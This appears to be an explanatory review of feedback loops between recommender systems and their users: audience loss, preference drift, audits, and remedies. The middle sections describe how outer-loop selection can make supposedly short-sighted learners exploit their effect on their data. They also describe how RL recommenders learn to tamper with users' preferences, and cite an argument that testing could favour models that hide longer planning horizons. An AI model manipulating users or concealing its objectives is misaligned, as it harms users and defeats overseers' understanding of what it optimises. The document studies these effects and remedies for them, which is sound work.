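Timescale separation holds perfectly here, because the calculation always uses weights that have fully settled for the current audience. The slow loop can still change direction. At the start, the settled recommender was better than chance for both groups and both were growing, so an analyst who examined it then would not have predicted that one group would disappear.

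Relying on the usual measure of quality, the share of correct guesses among people who use the service, would make things worse. That share rises from 71 percent at the start to 99 percent at the end, so a manager who watched only that figure would see steady improvement while half the potential audience left.

The outcome can also depend on the starting arrival rates. In the baseline with a mainstream share of 0.4, once mainstream listeners always turn up, niche listeners stay if their arrival rate is above about 0.74 and gradually leave if it is below. A service that began with both rates at 1 would keep both groups, while one that began with both at 0.5 would not.

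It is less clear whether real services have the separation. Shashidhar and colleagues argue that listeners tolerate poor recommendations for a while, whereas the model updates constantly. But a model that updates often can still change slowly, as YouTube Music's probably does.

### What the logs show

The production data contain about 410 million interactions between listeners and songs. Shashidhar and colleagues divided songs into popular and niche by how often people played them. They called listeners popular-heavy if at least 70 percent of their interactions were with popular songs, niche-heavy if at least 70 percent were with niche songs, and mixed otherwise. They counted a listener as lost after 30 days in a row without an interaction. The service lost close to half of its niche-heavy listeners and a quarter of its popular-heavy ones.

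Listeners who left had also tended to click on songs further down the recommendation list. This is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism because it suggests that the recommender ranked the songs they wanted too low.

The rest of the exercise is simulation. The team learned features for each listener from the interactions, sorted everyone into two groups at a 50 percent cut-off, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each group. The fitted values met the condition for losing niche listeners, and the simulated service had lost them after 100,000 steps. Shashidhar and colleagues call this concrete evidence that the model captures bias in real systems, which seems too strong. The features came from real listeners, but the team assumed that wrong guesses drive people away, partly because it had seen a link between mismatch and departure in its own data. The simulation shows that a service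 with this kind of audience would lose its niche listeners if that assumption were true.

Several other things could produce the difference in departures, including the 30-day rule. *ChOracle* (2019) points out that a level of activity that signals departure in a heavy user may not signal it in a light one. Someone who opens an app at random about once a month has a 37 percent chance of not opening it in any given 30 days, compared with about 1 percent for someone who opens it weekly. If niche-heavy listeners are lighter users, the rule will count more of them as lost.

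People also leave for reasons that have nothing to do with recommendations. In online games, according to *Game Data Mining Competition on Churn Prediction and Survival Analysis* (2018), loyal players seldom quit, and those who do often quit because of something outside the game. Niche listeners might have found a rival with a better catalogue for their kind of music, or might like variety in services as well as in songs. *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering* (2016) compares a Last.fm listener who quit with one who stayed, and finds that the one who quit had much less steady tastes. Two listeners are very weak evidence, but unsteady tastes could plausibly lead people both to seek out obscure music and to leave the service.

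The service could settle much of this by improving recommendations for a random half of its niche listeners and checking whether more of them stayed than in the other half.

### Equalising the errors

As a remedy, Shashidhar and colleagues propose making the recommender equally accurate for both groups, and they report that this reduced the bias in their experiments. The reversal example shows why this should work. Among recommenders of the same form, the one that is equally accurate for both groups and better than chance is right for 73 percent of each group. Both arrival rates then rise to 1 and stay there. Accuracy for mainstream listeners is lower than the initial 87 percent, but the service as a whole gains because it is right for 73 percent of all potential listeners instead of 99 percent of half of them.

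This trade is probably harder in practice than in the model, which assumes that mainstream listeners keep coming as long as the recommender does better than a coin toss. Real mainstream listeners might leave if their recommendations got worse.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) tests the same remedy against other definitions of fairness. In its model, new users keep joining, so a group's long-run size is the number of newcomers per period divided by the fraction of members who leave. If two groups have equal numbers of newcomers but lose 10 and 20 percent of their members each period, the first ends up twice as large. When errors drive people away, equal error rates lead to equal departure rates, and the groups keep the proportions in which they join. In the simulations, three other rules (one cut-off for everyone,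 equal false-positive rates, and equal shares of favourable decisions) left an audience made up mostly of one group, even in cases where the other had more newcomers.

Zhang and colleagues draw the general lesson that a fairness rule has to equalise whatever makes people leave, so uncertainty about the cause is a practical problem. If niche listeners leave because the catalogue lacks their music, better guesses about who they are won't keep them.

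Equalising also requires the service to know which group each user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this by training the model to do well on the worst plausible mix of users, which puts extra weight on people it currently serves badly. In a text-completion task with paid online workers, this raised satisfaction among minority users. Both methods need some data on the neglected group, so they are easier to apply before most of its members have left.

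### When tastes move instead

*When Online Algorithms Influence the Environment* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024), an earlier paper that shares two authors with the music study, models listeners who never leave but whose tastes change. Each recommendation pulls a user's preferences a small step towards the recommended item, while the recommender fits those preferences as if they were constant. The preferences and the recommender change at the same speed, so there is no timescale separation.

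Lankireddy and colleagues found that the result depends on how often the recommender explores, which means trying items it does not expect the user to like best. With enough exploration, the system has only one resting state, and everyone's preferences become the same. Groups with different favourites can persist when the recommender explores little, because users drift towards whichever items it keeps showing them.

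*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), a longer version of the work, lets preferences and the recommender change at different speeds. The set of possible resting states did not depend on the ratio of the two speeds. In one simulation, preferences ended at the same point whether they moved a hundred times slower than the recommender or ten times faster, although the paths looked very different. An analyst can therefore list the possible resting states of such a system without assuming that one part changes much faster than the other. Predicting which resting state it reaches is harder. The paper's theorem that all of them are stable cannot be right in general, because with two opposite items and little exploration, an exactly neutral user is at rest but any small preference grows.

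The same work includes a simulated counterpart to the lost niche listener, a user who made only 2 percent of the visits and had a profile close to that of someone who made 49 percent. The recommender had too little data to tell them apart, so it gave them similar recommendations, and the rare visitor's tastes came to match the frequent visitor's.

Plays of niche songs fall whether a service changes its listeners' tastes or loses those listeners, so telling the two apart requires following individuals over time, not just the service's totals. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) deals with the same ambiguity on Reddit and attributes the visible changes in polarisation to who stayed, not to people changing their minds. The 30-day rule in the music study counts only departures, so it would miss any niche listener who stayed and came to prefer the hits.

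### A by-product of learning

The link-cutting test has the same result for this recommender as for the retrained coin prediction. If bad recommendations no longer drove anyone away, training on today's visitors would produce exactly the same weights. The recommender's measured accuracy improves when niche listeners leave, but the recommender is not trained to make them leave.

By the definition used here, the loss of niche listeners is a by-product, although the coupled system can look more purposeful. In the baseline with equal shares, a campaign that brought every listener back would fail, because *p*\* at full attendance is about 0.485 and niche listeners would start leaving again. With a mainstream share of 0.4, though, a campaign that lifted niche arrivals above the tipping point would work permanently. And if the company equalised the errors, neither the recommender nor the listeners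 would empty the niche group in some other way.

Competition between services also looks purposeful. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models users who sometimes follow habit and otherwise pick whichever service predicts best for them. Each service trains only on its own users, yet together their updates reduce the total error that all the services make on the users they have, which nobody set as a target. When habit decides at least half of the choices, each service ends up fitted to the people who already prefer it and may be arbitrarily bad for everyone else. The falling total shows only that the services settle, which they can do without pursuing a goal.

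Managers could change this verdict without intending to. If they kept whichever version was most accurate for current listeners after several months, they would favour versions that had driven away the listeners who were hardest to serve.

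## Selecting among short-sighted learners

A manager who keeps whichever version of a model is most accurate after several months rewards an effect on users that the model's own training ignores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in small simulations that this kind of selection can change what a system learns to do, even if every learner in it is short-sighted and the measure of performance stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had raised the problem in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

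### Incentives that stay hidden

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data that the learner's own outputs cause. If a program that predicts car crashes is trained on summer data and then used in snow, its data have shifted, but the shift is not auto-induced because the program did not cause the snow. A music service that loses its niche listeners through bad recommendations has caused a shift in who its users are. If it changes its listeners' tastes, it has caused a shift in what a given user will click on. Some of these shifts are welcome, as when drivers heed a collision warning and avoid the crash that the system predicted.

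Performative prediction covers much of the same feedback, but it mainly studies where retraining ends up. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know which training methods lead a learner to exploit the feedback. They define three conditions:

- An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.
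- The incentive is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

Researchers routinely hide incentives from the systems they train. For example, they keep the final test out of a classifier's training data because the classifier would score better if it memorised the answers. Similarly, training a recommender only on immediate clicks can hide the benefit of driving away users who are hard to predict.

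A myopic recommender may still change its users by accident, because hiding an incentive from a learner does not forbid the behaviour. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to giving the learner an incentive to keep people's preferences fixed, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument.

A learner's good behaviour is weak evidence that an incentive is hidden from it, because it may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive due to limited capacity, too little training or chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" simple enough for a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

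### Population-based training

Most of their experiments use an outer loop that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Several learners train in parallel, each with its own weights and settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. After a fixed interval, the program scores all the learners and replaces the worst 20 percent with copies from the best 20 percent, including both weights and settings. It then makes small random changes to the settings, for example multiplying a learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

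The score used to select learners can differ from the quantity each learner optimises. In an example from Jaderberg and colleagues, the goal was to bring two numbers to zero, but each of two learners initially worked on only one of them. Without copying, each learner scored about 0.4 out of a possible 1.2. When the weaker learner copied the stronger one every four steps and slightly changed its direction, the learners reached the maximum. Most of the improvement came from copying. On a set of navigation and memory games, the method raised average performance from 93 to 106 percent of a human's.

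Population-based training copies weights as well as settings, so it can select a behaviour directly, while many other tuning methods choose only the settings and leave the weights to training. It also selects many times during a single training run. These two features make it an especially strong outer loop, so the effect is easier to find there than in most other methods.

### A prediction that makes the next one easier

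In the prediction test, a learner guesses two numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, in each round, with no information to base its guesses on. Both average zero. The variance of *y*₂ is always 1. The variance of *y*₁ is normally σ², but it falls to zero if the learner's previous guess for *y*₂ was above 0.5. The penalty is the squared error.

For the current round, the best guess is 0 for both numbers. Raising the guess for *y*₂ to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes σ² from the expected error in the next round. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 has a total expected error of 2 per round, and one that always guesses just over 0.5 for *y*₂ has about 1.25. In performative prediction terms, guessing 0 is stable and guessing just over 0.5 is optimal.

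Gradient descent adjusts the guesses to reduce the present error, without accounting for their effect on the next round, so it keeps pulling the guess for *y*₂ back towards 0. Krueger and colleagues found that learners trained this way passed the test by not sacrificing present accuracy for an easier next round. When the researchers added population-based training with a large population, the learners often failed.

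Selection can only work if some learners already guess above 0.5. These are likely to be learners with a high learning rate, because their guesses jump towards each new value of *y*₂ and will sometimes land above 0.5 by chance.

### Playing against one's past self

The other unit test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the agent plays against its own previous move.

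| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. If an agent cooperates with probability *q* in every round, its average reward is (*q* − 1)/2, so raising *q* by ten percentage points adds 0.05 to the long-run average. A myopic learner treats the previous move as fixed, so the same change looks like a loss of 0.05.

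The agents used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, and ignored all future rewards. An agent passes if it mostly defects, because the test is meant to check whether a supposedly myopic learner really is one. Without an outer loop, the agents passed.

With population-based training, many of the short-sighted learners learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that this failure required a large enough population and a short interval between selections. A large population is more likely to include an agent that cooperates unusually often, and frequent selection gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

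### Why selection after every step can be enough

Krueger and colleagues scored each agent only on the last round of the selection interval, and agents still learned to cooperate when the interval was a single round. These results count against the obvious explanation, which is that selection works over a longer horizon than the learners do, so an agent that cooperates throughout a ten-round interval has time to benefit from its earlier moves.

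Their other explanation is that an agent's current behaviour correlates with its previous behaviour. The weights change little from one round to the next, so an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, and its current score includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Myopic training compares two moves in the same situation, while selection compares agents in the different situations they have created.

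Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one starts to defect. The only training is that the program replaces the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest after every round. They work through the first two rounds below, and the rest follow from the same rules.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Replacement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 copies agent 1 |
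| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 2 |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 3 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 copies agent 3 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 copies agent 3 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | None needed |

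Defection raises an agent's score once, spreads to one other agent and then dies out. But cooperation could not start among defectors under the same rules. A lone cooperator would score −1 against the others' −0.5, and the program would replace it before it could benefit. If selection happened every two rounds instead, the cooperator would score 0 in the second round and the program would copy it. Selection after every round can therefore preserve cooperation more easily than it can create it. In the experiments, the agents began with random tendencies to cooperate, so there was usually some cooperation to preserve.

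Two control experiments distinguish between the explanations. In one, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over an interval. Agents learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one round, as expected if the longer-horizon explanation is right.

The other control had no outer loop. It used a version of Q-learning that estimates the value of each move by averaging the rewards that followed it. The agent usually picks the move with the higher estimate, but picks at random 10 percent of the time. When an agent has been cooperating, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and earn 0. During a run of defections, most defections earn −0.5. The average for cooperation can therefore be as high as the average for defection, even though defecting would earn more whichever move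 came before.

In three of the five Q-learning runs shown in the main results, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Of all 30 runs, 10 failed in this way, and runs of 50,000 rounds showed the same pattern. The result is fragile, though, because the agents always learned to defect unless Krueger and colleagues started each one in the cooperative state and gave it an artificial memory of a defection that earned −0.5.

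### Long intervals and greedy selection

The preference for short intervals is surprising at first, because a longer interval should give a change that helps only later more time to show its benefit. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found that frequent selection makes population-based training greedy. For example, a lower learning rate often brings a quick gain, so frequent selection spreads low rates through the population, and the learners get stuck on a mediocre solution. Selecting less often avoids some of this but keeps bad learners in training for longer.

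The two findings are compatible because the delays are so different. In the unit tests, an investment is rewarded in the next round, so a very short interval is long enough. A longer interval mainly gives myopic training more time to undo the investment. In the prediction test, with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent takes roughly 9 to 18 rounds to move a guess from 0.6 to 0.5, depending on whether the loss adds or averages the two errors. In the robot-control tasks that Doulazmi and colleagues used, the benefit of a good learning rate might take many millions of steps to appear.

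One solution to short-sighted selection is to divide 32 learners into four groups and select within each group at a different frequency, with selection in the slowest group happening one fiftieth as often as in the fastest. If a learner from a slower group beats one from a faster group, the faster group can copy the winner's weights and settings. A slower group copies only weights from a faster one, to avoid importing its short-sighted settings. In experiments, this improved long-run performance. Such a population might discover both quick and slow ways of changing its data, although the experiments did not test for that.

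If the learners settled completely between selections, they would all guess close to 0 whatever their learning rates, so the prediction test would give selection almost no differences to act on. Good timescale separation would then hide the incentive, because the learners differ only in settings that do not affect where they settle.

### Selection in a simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click. Showing an article always increases that user type's interest in similar articles. It also changes how often those users come back, depending on how much they like the article.

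Krueger and colleagues gave each of 20 recommenders its own copy of the service, all starting with the same users. Every ten steps, population-based training copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate ones, without changing any settings. The team ran 20 trials with this selection and 20 without it, using matching random seeds.

With selection, accuracy rose faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. These additional changes are the relevant evidence about incentives. In a typical run, a single type of user dominated the audience after a few hundred steps, but that alone is weak evidence about incentives, because Krueger and colleagues built the feedback into the service, where it operates even without selection.

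Better recommenders might cause more drift simply because they show people things they like. To allow for this, Krueger and colleagues compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Selection was associated with more drift above 60 percent accuracy and less drift below it. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

This comparison helps but is not conclusive, because drift also affects accuracy. A recommender whose audience has narrowed by chance becomes more accurate, and selection then copies it into services with other audiences. A cleaner experiment would let the recommenders change their own users but score every recommender on the same fixed panel of simulated users. If selection still produced the extra drift, the benefit of an easier audience could not be the cause.

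The results also depend on the simulation's setup. They hold qualitatively when the user types start with roughly equal shares of the audience and the mix of users changes faster than individual interests. Krueger and colleagues set these rates of change to 0.03 and 0.003, respectively, though the two numbers are not directly comparable. They call their model an extremely crude representation of reality.

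### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, changing copies after every step. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner revisits a copy before the next selection.

With context swapping, an agent that cooperates in the self-play test leaves the benefit to whichever agent arrives next. This raises the newcomer's score and lowers the cooperator's relative position, so selection favours defection, as myopic training does. Context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of plain learners in both unit tests, and eliminated them in the Q-learning runs. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time, possibly because the next agent in a small population is often a copy of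 the previous one, so cooperation still benefits agents of the same kind.

Context swapping had no significant effect on drift in the news recommender. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the service develop different audiences, and a recommender that suits one may not suit another. Without population-based training, swapping mostly made learning harder. It may also matter that readers' new interests last, so every recommender in the rotation inherits them, whereas an agent's move in the self-play test affects only the next round.

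### From learning algorithms to finished models

The unit tests assess a method of training, so they are hard to apply to a model that has already finished training. In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, one of the tests' inventors considers how to apply them to language models. One option is to describe the self-play game in a prompt, but the inventor expects the result to depend heavily on the wording, and prefers to train the model further on the game with myopic reinforcement learning. A model that still cooperated would be worrying, although it might only be imitating cooperative behaviour in its training text. The post contains no results.

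Carlsmith (2023), in *Two Concepts of an "Episode"*, uses the results of Krueger and colleagues to argue that developers can be wrong about how far ahead their training rewards a model for planning. For example, developers might train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the agent that does best in the last game. They may think of each game as a separate episode, but an agent would gain by sacrificing an early game if that helped it in the last one. Carlsmith adds that outer loops may exert much weaker selection pressure than gradient descent, particularly when they are informal, as when researchers try several methods and keep the best. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests are consistent with this, since selection overcame myopic training only with large populations and short intervals between rounds of selection.

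A forum post, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, applies similar reasoning to language models that seek reward. It argues that reinforcement learning tends to favour models that seek reward only within the current episode, while developers' repeated testing could favour models that hide longer horizons. The post rates the short horizon as more likely, at 55 percent, based on judgment rather than measurement.

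### Launch decisions as selection

Launch decisions have the basic structure of population-based training. A company trains models on one quantity, scores them on another after users have had time to react, and builds on the winner. Wang and colleagues describe YouTube's automated experiments in these terms, with agents that look for the configuration whose trained model does best on the company's main metrics and end live tests that are going badly.

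The outer process at YouTube can also change more than the one in the unit tests, because its agents can rewrite the reward. For instance, they might find that people watch shared videos for longer and propose a reward that gives more weight to sharing. Models trained on different rewards still differ after they have fully settled. Complete timescale separation would therefore still leave differences to select on, unlike in the prediction test.

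In other ways, launch decisions are a weaker form of selection. A company tests far fewer versions than the 1,000 learners in the largest unit test, and it waits days or months between decisions. People and language models can also reject a version for reasons other than its score, and YouTube's system limits how much certain other metrics may change. A company's measurements are much less noisy, though, because an A/B test can average over millions of people, while a learner's score in the unit tests comes from a single round. The company therefore doesn't need a large population of versions to identify a small improvement.

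The effect of selection also depends on the metric. Krueger and colleagues selected news recommenders for accuracy, which can improve when unpredictable users leave. Total watch time and daily users fall when people leave, but a company that selects for either could still favour versions that change people's interests, as in the example of the service that gave viewers a taste for series.

The unit tests also don't show whether an outer loop would find a new route to its goal. In the prediction test, selection would favour 0 again if guessing above 0.5 stopped reducing the next round's error, so selection does depend on that effect. But the test offers no other way to make the next round easier, whereas a company has many because its engineers and agents can invent new features and rewards.

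Some automated outer loops revise a single configuration rather than keep a population of learners. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a language model repeatedly adjusts a live recommender. On a video service, it decides how many candidates each source may contribute. Every three days it reviews the measured effects of its last change and its records from the previous three cycles, then makes another change under human supervision. With no rival learners to copy, the system improves by reasoning about its own past decisions.

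Users can take a month to show half of their response to a ranking change, so by the longer-horizon explanation, a loop that scores configurations over three days should mostly miss slow changes in users. The correlation explanation is less reassuring. If the same people stayed in the test group and the configuration changed only gradually, each score would include the effects of earlier, similar configurations on those people. Reassigning users to groups every cycle would remove most of the advantage a configuration gets from these earlier effects, much as context swapping does, but it would also hide slow improvements that the company wants to find.

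## Do recommenders change users to suit themselves?

A recommender can learn to exploit its effect on users without any outer loop if its own training credits it for later clicks. More and more companies train recommenders this way, using reinforcement learning that rewards recommendations for increasing engagement over a session or longer. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call the danger "user tampering", meaning that the recommender changes what people like or believe because this makes its later recommendations more successful.

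### Learners rewarded for later clicks

The argument starts from a causal diagram in which the recommender uses a record of a user's past clicks to choose an article, the user's response updates the record, and the reward depends on the update. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a variable for the user's actual interests, which the recommender never observes. In their example, two students click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

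A recommendation can therefore earn reward by getting a click now or by changing the user's interests so that later articles get more clicks. Designers usually want only the first, but a click earns the same reward whether or not earlier recommendations changed the user's interests.

Tampering is "learnable" if the recommender could raise its expected reward by changing the user's interests. A recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations had no effect on later interests. This second definition is a link-cutting test that cuts the link from recommendations to interests.

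To see whether a learner would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated readers who each receive 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" reader, for example, initially clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Each time left-wing readers receive a right-wing article, their click rate for left-wing articles rises by a random factor, up to a ceiling of 75 percent. Right-wing readers' click rate for right-wing articles rises in the same way when they receive left-wing articles, and centrists' click rates stay fixed.

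Suppose, as an invented figure, that the factor is always 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks from the strong-left reader on average. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would earn about 18, because the first seven raise the click rate to its ceiling. In a session of eight articles or fewer, even one opposing article would lose more clicks than it gained. Whether a recommender benefits from learning to tamper therefore depends on how far ahead its training counts clicks.

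The learner used a form of Q-learning that estimates the total later reward of each choice. It offered left-wing readers mostly left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of reader it had. It then offered them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and followed the same pattern with four kinds of reader that were absent from its training. It kept offering centrists what they already liked.

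The centrists serve as a rough control, since the recommender could not change them. To test the definition directly, one would retrain the learner with the polarising effect switched off and compare the two policies. Still, it is hard to find another reason for the recommender to show a long run of articles that few readers click on.

A comparison with a simple recommender is less convincing. That recommender chose the first ten articles at random, then stuck to the source with the best click rate, and earned rewards similar to the learner's. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the learner tampered even though safer policies did about as well. They concede that the simple recommender may polarise readers a little by chance, but the effect could be large. Ten random choices include about three opposing articles, and if each multiplies the click rate by 1.1, three would raise it from 40 to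 about 53 percent.

The experiment makes it plausible that an ordinary learning system will find such a strategy if one exists. It cannot show that one exists on a real service, because the polarising effect was built into the simulation.

### Penalising changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that a company predict how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. They train a neural network on past interactions to estimate what a person's preferences will be after each choice, then simulate users interacting with the new recommender. They have to assume how preferences lead to choices, because nobody observes preferences directly.

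The penalty scores each item a user picks against three sets of preferences: those the user has at that moment, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed with a feed of random items. Training then maximises a weighted sum of the three scores.

As an invented example, suppose a recommender can either keep someone on cooking videos or turn them into a fan of political quarrels. Cooking is worth 2 by all three standards. The quarrels are worth 4 by the changed person's preferences, −1 by the original preferences and 0 by the random-feed ones. Ordinary training counts only the changed person's preferences, so the quarrels score higher, 4 to 2. With equal weights, the penalised version adds all three values, so cooking scores higher, 6 to 3.

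Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices are more predictable in some regions of preference space than in others, so a recommender gains by moving users into the more predictable regions. In the oracle setting, both training and scoring used the simulated users' true preferences.

| Recommender | Score by the preferences it induced | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
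|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scores best on engagement, the usual measure, but this is the engagement of users whose preferences it has already changed. Judged by their original preferences, what those users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender gets 30 percent less engagement than without it, but only 8 percent less than an ordinary myopic recommender.

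A company would have to work with estimated preferences, which can make a manipulative recommender look better than it is. When Carroll and colleagues scored the unpenalised long-horizon recommender with their learned model of users, its scores rose from −0.08 to 1.28 and from −1.09 to 2.05. The penalised recommender still ranked higher overall, so the estimates were more useful for comparing recommenders than for judging how much harm one would do.

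The designer has to choose the baseline, and neither of the two options is neutral. Using initial preferences treats every later change of mind as suspect, including changes people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who had access to all content and full control over how their preferences developed. No such people exist, so they use the random feed instead. But a random feed reflects the mix of content in the catalogue, so if most political videos on a service came from one side, the preference changes treated as natural might favour that side. The designer also sets the weights, and could make the penalty too small to matter.

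The penalty also does not make a recommender indifferent to its influence. People are more likely to choose things that score well by their initial preferences if they still have those preferences, so the recommender gains by keeping people as they were. It would probably behave differently if it could not influence anyone, which counts as exploiting tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that actively keeps preferences from changing, and they combine several measures partly to avoid this.

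Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a different design, in which the parts of a recommender that represent other parties, such as creators, plan ahead but the part that represents the user's engagement does not. This would remove the incentive to tamper, but some of the effect would remain. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the myopic recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less far.

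### Retraining without planning

Simulations of shops show how much repeated retraining can change what people buy when nothing in the system plans ahead. Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) started from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two more years, retraining the recommender every month. At each purchase, a simulated customer took something from a list of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently of the list. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with 1,021 Amazon customers and added 366 listeners from the music site Last.fm.

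Both studies measure diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to a single item. An individual's coefficient covers only the items that person has bought or played. Someone who plays one artist nine times and another once has a coefficient of 0.4. Someone who plays two artists five times each has a coefficient of 0, as does someone who plays ten artists once each. The coefficient therefore measures how evenly people spread their choices, regardless of how many different items they try.

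Across the studies, as more shoppers follow recommendations, the population's purchases usually become more concentrated, while individuals' purchases tend to become more even. In the 2025 study, going from no adoption to full adoption lowered the individual coefficient by 11 to 35 percent, depending on the recommender, and collective diversity fell by up to 28 percent. In the 2026 study, the individual effect in retail was mild and sometimes reversed at intermediate adoption rates, but one recommender raised the collective coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95. In music, individual listening became much more even, and collective concentration changed little.

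The two studies differ most on how individual diversity changes over time. The 2025 study compared final states at different adoption rates and concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. In 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each simulated population month by month, and found that individual diversity declined at every adoption rate. Customers who relied heavily on recommendations started with more evenly spread purchases, but their purchases also became less diverse as retraining continued.

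The decline also occurred when the adoption rate was zero, so recommendations cannot be its whole cause. When simulated customers choose independently, 40 percent of the items they consider are ones they have often bought before and another 40 percent are current bestsellers, which could by itself narrow their purchases. Comparing results across adoption rates therefore gives better evidence about the recommender than the downward trend does.

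None of this amounts to a goal of concentrating demand. The recommenders learn to predict purchases, and popular products are often safe predictions. The rise in concentration gradually slowed, but that is weak evidence of a goal.

Replacing the recommender is a more informative test. In the 2025 study, full adoption of the LightGCN model made customers' purchases 110 percent more similar to one another, while full adoption of NeuMF made them 33 percent less similar. If the coupled system had been pursuing uniformity, it should have reached it by other means when the model changed.

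### Audits that replay a user's choices

On a real service, a feed full of partisan videos could reflect the recommender's influence or the viewer's taste. To separate the two, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used bots that copied real people (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023). Four bots first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history, while the other three followed fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar.

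The team did this for 125 people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right content, and recorded 1,304 sequences of 120 videos. On average, the bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in the person's history. The bots' viewing did not become noticeably more or less extreme over time.

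In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right suggestions practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. The homepage adapted more slowly, and a longer history slowed it further.

These results count against the idea that YouTube in 2021 and 2022 was pulling typical viewers towards extremes. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat what a person watched next as that person's preference. YouTube may have helped form that preference over earlier years, and may have recommended some of those videos. Because the bots' tastes could not change, the study describes the inference loop without user adaptation. That is reasonable for an evening's viewing but not for several years of it.

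Audits of other platforms have also found recommendations that lead accounts away from a narrow range of content. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that automated Twitter accounts that took the site's suggestions of whom to follow built less homogeneous networks than accounts that ignored them. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts run by language models and found that TikTok soon moved them towards popular, safe topics.

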